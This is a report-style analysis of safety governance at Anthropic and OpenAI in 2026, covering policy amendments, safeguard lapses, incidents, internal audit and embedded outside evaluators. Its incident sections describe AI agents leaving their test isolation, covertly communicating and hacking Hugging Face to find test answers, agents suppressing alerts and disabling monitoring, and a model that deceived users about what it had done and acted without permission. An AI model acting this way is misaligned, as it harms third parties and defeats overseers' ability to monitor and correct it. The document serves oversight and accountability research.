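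Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's documents from that month. In an earlier amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. The statements are compatible because the declaration rested on the progress Anthropic expected from future models. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer evidence.

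However, the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it once would have. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have called for security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause. Under version 3.4, it mainly leads to more monitoring, security work and outside review. Anthropic had removed the most demanding consequence nine months before it declared the threshold met, although the old escape clause might have let it continue anyway.

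### A delay that no rule clearly required

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale research continues during the pause, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

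This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having committed to it. But Anthropic decided how long to wait and what counts as enough progress, and it can change its mind about both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until these measures are in the RSP, Anthropic could abandon them without a board vote or an entry in the changelog.

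Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This is similar to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also apply to Anthropic's rivals. His position is consistent with the company's argument about collective action, but he is also admitting that voluntary policies are not enough.

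### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has also loosened its commitments. Its framework had used fixed risk ratings to bar deployment or further development. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. This leaves more to executives' judgment, but the new version also requires staff to produce more formal evidence.

The 2025 version also added the clause that lets OpenAI reduce its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. This clause is harder to trigger than Anthropic's old escape clause, because the rival must have released the system, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful company able to build a dangerous model could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI is not known to have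 used its clause.

OpenAI announced the current rewrite of its 2025 framework on 18 August 2026, after its models attacked another company's systems. It has since published procedures that add to its duties, but it does not appear to have released a replacement framework by early December. UA.News reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Staff cannot tell from that policy proposal which parts of the existing framework will survive.

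### What a changelog can and cannot secure

Anthropic's amendments have not all gone in one direction. The table sorts the main changes by their effect on the company's duties.

| RSP version | Changes that loosened a duty | Changes that tightened a duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; no tests fixed in advance | A threshold for AI research; a positive case that each model is far enough below the thresholds |
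| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests early | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Less protection required against insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause; security against states becomes a recommendation for the industry | Regular Risk Reports that cover some internal models; public safety goals; an effort to match rivals' better safeguards when the cost is comparable |
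| 3.1 (April 2026) | A harder test for the AI research threshold | None |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | The trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | A narrower threshold for novel weapons | None |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Steady progress does not count towards the AI research threshold; fewer staff must see the full Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose every redaction |

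Anthropic has become more open about its risks but promises less about what it will do if they are high. Most of the duties it has tightened concern reporting and review, while most of those it has loosened concern when it must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

We can make this comparison only because Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and explains its changes. Employees, journalists and legislators can use those versions to hold the company to its promises, and the company would find it difficult to deny having made them. The August 2026 Risk Report also has a section on changes to the policy since February, so readers can see when the standard has changed.

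The explanations are not always complete, though. On its updates page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as a set of minor clarifications and omits the abandoned promise about the next safety level, which appears only in the policy's changelog. Anthropic also says on the page that neither of the two changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the substance, but the changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold. For several smaller amendments, Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every altered word. By late May 2026 the page had no such copy for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, though so much had changed that one might have been hard to read.

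OpenAI has had a similar problem. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes to its Preparedness Framework did not mention a reduced requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

A better changelog would fix these omissions, but it would still only record decisions the company had already made. California's law has the same limit, because large developers must publish and explain material changes to their legal frameworks but do not need outside approval.

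## Have these structures caught failures in practice?

Routine tests and monitoring have caught several problems at Anthropic and OpenAI, including one in a model that OpenAI then decided not to release. But the most serious known failures went on for weeks or months, and some came to light only because of an outside event. No responsible officer, safety committee or formal staff report is known to have been the first to find a problem.

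### Four lapses in Anthropic's first year

Anthropic's earliest known lapses were small, and the company found them itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and reported four shortfalls. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tasks without amending the policy. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

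The last shortfall was that staff had not designed the tests in one subject to establish the safety margin the policy called for. A model that passed was supposed to remain below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict this, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. The missing techniques were more worrying because leaving them out could make a dangerous model look safe, though staff had disclosed the problem in an internal report. In the other three cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the policy. For the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff do, by having them track such gaps systematically.

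### Eleven months without biological filters

The largest known lapse at Anthropic involved the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The company first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 Risk Report.

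Anthropic had always planned to allow some exceptions to its safeguards. In 2024 it described a system for loosening them for a partner after checking the partner's trustworthiness and what it wanted to do. But outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the safeguards were meant to stop.

A setting meant for internal use had turned off the logging as well as the filters, so the normal review process had no logs to examine. The February 2026 Risk Report did not cover the contractor platforms, so the experts who drafted it and the executives who approved it missed a gap that existed at the time.

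After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful uses, but no clear misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends heavily on the model having flagged the right transcripts, because staff read only 92.

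Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, four months after closing it, and corrected its February risk rating accordingly. It warned that it now thought other similar problems were more likely to exist. It said it was publishing such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

It is unclear whether an employee, a routine check or something else led Anthropic to discover the missing filters. In the same month, however, an outside tip alerted it to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters, while Anthropic was restricting the model because of its hacking ability.

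Anthropic learned about the problem only when an outsider reported it. The company then contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

### Anthropic's tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability in environments that are supposed to be separate from real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which that separation failed. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during tests.

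The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. These dates come from a letter by Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, replying to Anthropic's answers to earlier questions. Casar (2026) concluded that nothing in those answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

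That conclusion is hard to dispute on the known facts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed the three incidents before the end of July, little more than a week after it started looking. The evidence was already in its transcripts. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

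Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs and had failed to answer most of his questions fully. The unanswered questions included:

- how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment
- whether the company had told the government, the public or those affected
- whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders

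Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold some details, because logs of a cyberattack could help other attackers. That would not explain why it didn't say when staff must escalate an incident. The company did agree to an independent review by the research organisation METR. It also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three incidents, but outsiders can't check that claim without the logs.

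### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

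The main warnings appear in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Incident-response leaders were still unaware of the significance in July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
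| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system, which had crashed | Took the system offline, closed known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged suspicious use of credentials | Stopped the tests, then linked them to the attack the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

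About eight weeks passed between the internal team's first sighting and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them had contributed. It is unclear whom the team told after noticing the problem in May. The responders in June and July seem to have treated the agents' activity as an ordinary security problem that they could solve by repairing the affected system. They did not see that the models themselves were the problem.

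OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

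The company's safety committees appear in the record only after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack, on 21 July, it said the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the investigation and receiving regular briefings. It later promised to review the findings with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). There is no sign that either body knew about the warnings in May, June or early July.

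OpenAI eventually disclosed a great deal. It published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside researchers had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the missed warnings came before those dates, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of why its staff did not act sooner.

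OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It already had a safety incident plan, a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, but these rules were not clear, and the decision on 27 June fell to whoever was on call.

In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

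### Who ordered OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI has not said publicly who ordered its pauses in training. It first paused after the Hugging Face attack, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The attack was one reason. The other was that OpenAI concluded on 7 August, based on its ordinary testing, that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

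According to Business Today, Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, told reporters that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. This suggests that safety leaders were enforcing the pause, but not that they had ordered it. The SSC's known power to halt a release does not clearly extend to training. OpenAI's executives most likely ordered the pause using their ordinary authority over the company's research.

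Anthropic saw no need to follow at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic announced its own delay at the end of November.

#### A fast alarm and a slow stop

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was much faster than in the earlier case, which was discovered in July after eight weeks.

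Staff manually stopped the agent about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. If this alert counted as serious, staff missed OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm by about two hours, in one of the rule's first real tests.

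OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, because the safety case for the run was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. One advantage of a safety case is that it puts such assumptions in writing, which gave the company a clear reason to stop when this one proved false.

The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that any research job using a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, the models stop answering.

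The monitoring system can now order a stop without waiting for a person, which should prevent another delay like September's. But this works only if agents don't interfere with the monitoring. According to an Associated Press report on the California complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI has also become clearer about who can approve training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that the safety-case guidelines OpenAI proposed in September name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval does not depend on one level of management.

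### A release that internal testing stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a check working before any known harm. OpenAI dropped its planned release in late September because of problems researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission and to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

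OpenAI's staff found a safety problem in the version due to follow GPT-6 Astra, and its leaders gave up the launch because of it. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so holding back the next version was probably a smaller sacrifice than cancelling a long-awaited model would have been. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, praised it for making the decision and being open about it.

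In July, OpenAI found a similar problem during limited internal use of its model for long tasks and temporarily withdrew the model from staff. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its test environment, according to OpenAI.

### What is known about staff reports?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published how many safety reports it has received, what came of them or how many employees have complained of retaliation. Employees may still have used the channels and got problems fixed without the public hearing about it. Others may have mentioned their concerns to a manager, or said nothing because they did not trust the process. The OpenAI team that saw agents misbehaving in May had the kind of information a reporting system is supposed to collect, but a count of formal reports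 might not have included it.

Insiders' public statements are easier to find. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The public learned about this only in June 2024, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise that month's open letter on the right to warn. Several OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.

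#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The most serious public allegation of retaliation also followed the Hugging Face attack. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and said she could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the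 company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust" that they had not disclosed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including to keep working with outside evaluators.

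Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, even if they work on safety. But less than three months after its worst known safety failure, OpenAI dismissed two people who had investigated it, so the company needed to explain the dismissals much more fully than it did.

The dismissals are weak evidence about how well OpenAI's formal reporting channels work, since the dispute seems to concern the researchers' other work. They may still affect whether people use those channels. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi predicts that employees will speak less freely whether or not the company was justified. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that, at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect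 whistleblowers.

### Who found the problems?

| Problem | What brought it to light | How long it lasted first |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses in Anthropic's early tests | The company's own review | Up to about a year |
| Missing biological filters at Anthropic | Unclear | Eleven months |
| Contractors' unauthorised use of Anthropic's models | An outside tip | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's models reaching real systems during tests | A review that began after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest case |
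| OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face | A security alert, after staff had missed or misjudged earlier signs | About eight weeks from the first sighting |
| An OpenAI agent reaching the internet in September | Automatic monitoring | 15 minutes |
| Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra | Testing before release | OpenAI found it before release |

Routine checks have the best record of catching failures, but only where the companies used them. Anthropic's filters and logs were off on the contractor platforms, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on its hacking tests. Both companies had focused on the models their customers use and paid less attention to contractors and internal experiments, and more testing of finished models would not have closed those gaps.

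Officers and committees mostly became involved after somebody else had found a problem, partly because a Responsible Scaling Officer or a SAG relies on reports from staff. Their information can therefore be no better than what the people and systems below them provide. For example, Anthropic's executives approved a Risk Report that overlooked the contractor platforms, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not understand what one of the company's own teams had seen weeks earlier.

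The public record probably makes the officers and reporting channels look less effective than they are. If an officer blocks a bad plan, or a manager acts on an employee's warning, there may be no incident to disclose. But the record also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Anthropic found its three test incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

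## What would make internal oversight more independent?

The people who check an AI company's safety decisions would be more independent if they reported to the board rather than the executives, and if outsiders had enough information to contradict the company. Banks and many other large companies employ internal auditors who report to the board. The leading AI developers do not appear to have such auditors for catastrophic risks, or have not disclosed them. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own rules, and in October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff.

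### The three lines of defence

Many companies organise risk management around a model called the "three lines of defence". Regulators began recommending it to banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which poor risk management had helped to cause. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts the model to AI companies:

- **First line:** the people who build and sell the products, who also manage the risks of doing so. At an AI company these are the researchers and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research.
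- **Second line:** specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

The first two lines are part of management, so the chief executive is in charge of both. Internal auditors report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Outside directors work part time and mostly see what the executives choose to show them, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

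If a research team reports that a model cannot help people make biological weapons, the second line should ask whether the test was hard enough. An internal auditor should find out whether anyone asked, what happened to their objections, and whether the team changed the test after seeing the first results.

### Which line is missing?

| Line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
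| First | Research and product teams | Research and product teams | They have strong reasons to launch quickly |
| Second | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the responsible scaling team and the compliance team | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the safety teams and Compliance | Their leaders also run research or depend on those who do |
| Third | Internal reviews of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), by people the policy does not identify | No known internal audit of catastrophic risks | Missing, or invisible to outsiders |

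Anthropic's second line is weak because Jared Kaplan, who appears to be the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, is also chief science officer, a post Schuett places at the top of the first line.

OpenAI's SAG is closer to a proper second line, since it challenges plans without making the final decision. But executives appoint its members, and the safety teams report to a vice president who is also responsible for research. Critics of the three-lines model found the same problem in banking, where supervisors who worked too closely with profit-making staff could adopt their attitude to risk.

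The compliance teams at both companies investigate reports from staff, which resembles auditing, but they are part of management and usually start work after somebody has complained. An auditor looks for problems without waiting for a complaint.

The third line, internal audit, is the least developed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found no sign that any frontier developer had one, although companies may have had structures they did not disclose. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) still found little evidence that anyone was independently checking the companies' governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

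Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft have internal auditors, but Schuett thought these teams often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. Microsoft does place its frontier framework under internal audit. The EU's code of practice may push other companies toward internal audit, because it requires internal checks whose results must go to the board or an equivalent body, though companies can choose who does the checking.

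### What internal auditors could check

Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether a company follows its framework in practice or only meets its formal requirements. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. This would help an employee whose complaint is about the RSO or the chief executive, because the auditor could take it to the board without going through either of them. Confidential information would also stay inside the company.

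Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of a model test its abilities and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Audits of the surrounding systems cover things such as logging, access controls and incident response. Audits of governance examine who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard and how a warning reaches the people in charge. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest.

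The failures of 2026 suggest that companies should start by auditing systems and governance. Anthropic's biological filters and logs were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. An auditor who listed every place where people could use the models and checked the filters on each would have had a good chance of noticing. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked on-call staff whom they would tell if an agent got out of its test environment. Neither check requires deep knowledge of machine learning.

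One objection to internal audit is that hardly anyone understands both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes hiring some auditors and training them in AI, and training some AI governance experts in auditing. This partly answers the objection, but it would take time, and the new auditors would still struggle to judge whether a biology test was hard enough.

Audits may also struggle to keep pace with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would lag about three releases behind. They recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules, which makes sense because a company's approval rules change less often than its models.

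The most serious objection is that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. A board can reduce this risk by appointing the auditors and setting their budget. At OpenAI, the auditors could report to the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair is not on the company's board. Anthropic's auditors could report to the board's safety and risk committee and send copies of their reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so the founders' allies on the board could not suppress a finding.

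Auditing would also slow companies down. Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, even though OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, and cites Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a company racing to release a model before its rivals may expect to lose more from a delay than from such mistakes.

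### Does this work in other industries?

The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 88% had adopted it, rising to 96% in finance. Schuett, who reports both surveys, found no high-quality study of whether the whole model helps companies keep risks at an acceptable level. The model also failed to prevent several past scandals, perhaps because those companies had applied it badly.

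The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. One study surveyed heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with others in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within one company is a sensible design, but the sample is small, and managers who have just been through an audit may perceive less risk even if the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies have linked internal audit to stronger financial controls and better detection of fraud.

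There is much more data on internal reporting. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of nearly two million internal reports linked frequent reporting to fewer fines and lawsuits, which supports giving staff a channel they will use. The finding applies only partly to AI, however. Fraud and harassment happen often enough for researchers to count the resulting lawsuits, but a catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, so nobody can measure whether companies with more internal reports have fewer catastrophes. Staff who report fraud can also often point to a false record, whereas many AI safety disputes are about whether a judgment was reasonable.

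AI companies can't simply copy another industry's methods. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. An auditor using a standard checklist could therefore miss the most important questions.

### Did the company follow its own rules?

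In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows the difference between reviewing compliance and reviewing adequacy. A compliance reviewer would check that the company followed each step of its approval procedure, and the report could have passed that check while still overlooking the contractor platforms. METR was reviewing adequacy when it concluded that Anthropic had not properly supported its rating for automated research.

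In the RSP, Anthropic promises to commission a compliance review approximately once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has made a similar commitment. Anthropic had made its promise by May 2025, so it should have had at least one review by now. It does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026, and the RSP does not require it to.

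Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for such reviews.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A "Big Four" accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical systems |
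| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its rules | No delay to its plans | Some plans wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some plans wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Anthropic's annual schedule matches the two higher levels, but its disclosure does not appear to reach even the lowest. The company could publish the overall result with little difficulty and without revealing trade secrets.

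It is hard to find one reviewer with all the necessary skills. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. A joint review would fill the gaps, though it would cost more and make it less clear who was responsible for a mistake.

Reviewers may learn how a company protects its models, so it is reasonable to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open and requiring reviewers to read the most sensitive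 documents in supervised rooms.

A reviewer who wants to be hired again may also go easy on the company. The RSP has strict conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers of Risk Reports and requires the LTBT to approve those reviewers, but it does not apply either safeguard to the compliance review. Extending both to that review would be a simple improvement.

Vague commitments limit what any reviewer can find. If a company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, a reviewer can hardly conclude that it broke its promise. Homewood and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to check, which would at least show the company which ones to rewrite. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent annual audits, so they will have less choice about whether to let reviewers in.

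### Outside evaluators inside the company

Problems can develop unnoticed between yearly reviews. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

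METR's team started the following month. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

Anthropic has set up three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at this level.
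- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval.
- At the highest, they work almost as employees. Only METR has this access so far.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

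Anthropic cannot block METR's publications but can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it agrees. These terms look better than those for METR's November study of research speed, from which Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. Sam McCandlish says that study was separate from the embedded team's work. The embedded team's terms will be properly tested when it wants to publish something commercially sensitive that doesn't clearly fall into the categories Anthropic can ask to remove.

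As of late November, METR's list of publications included no report from the embedded team. METR's earlier visits suggest that this kind of access can be useful. In March, it reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week visit to OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Outsiders could not have found these weaknesses from a system card.

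#### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Scripps News notes that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that does not address friendships. Anthropic could apply its existing rule for reviewers of Risk Reports, which excludes people who are related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. It could then confirm publicly that all six researchers and their managers meet it.

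Staffing is a problem, since Anthropic had nearly 900 employees for each METR researcher in September. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would still rather have the six than nobody. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

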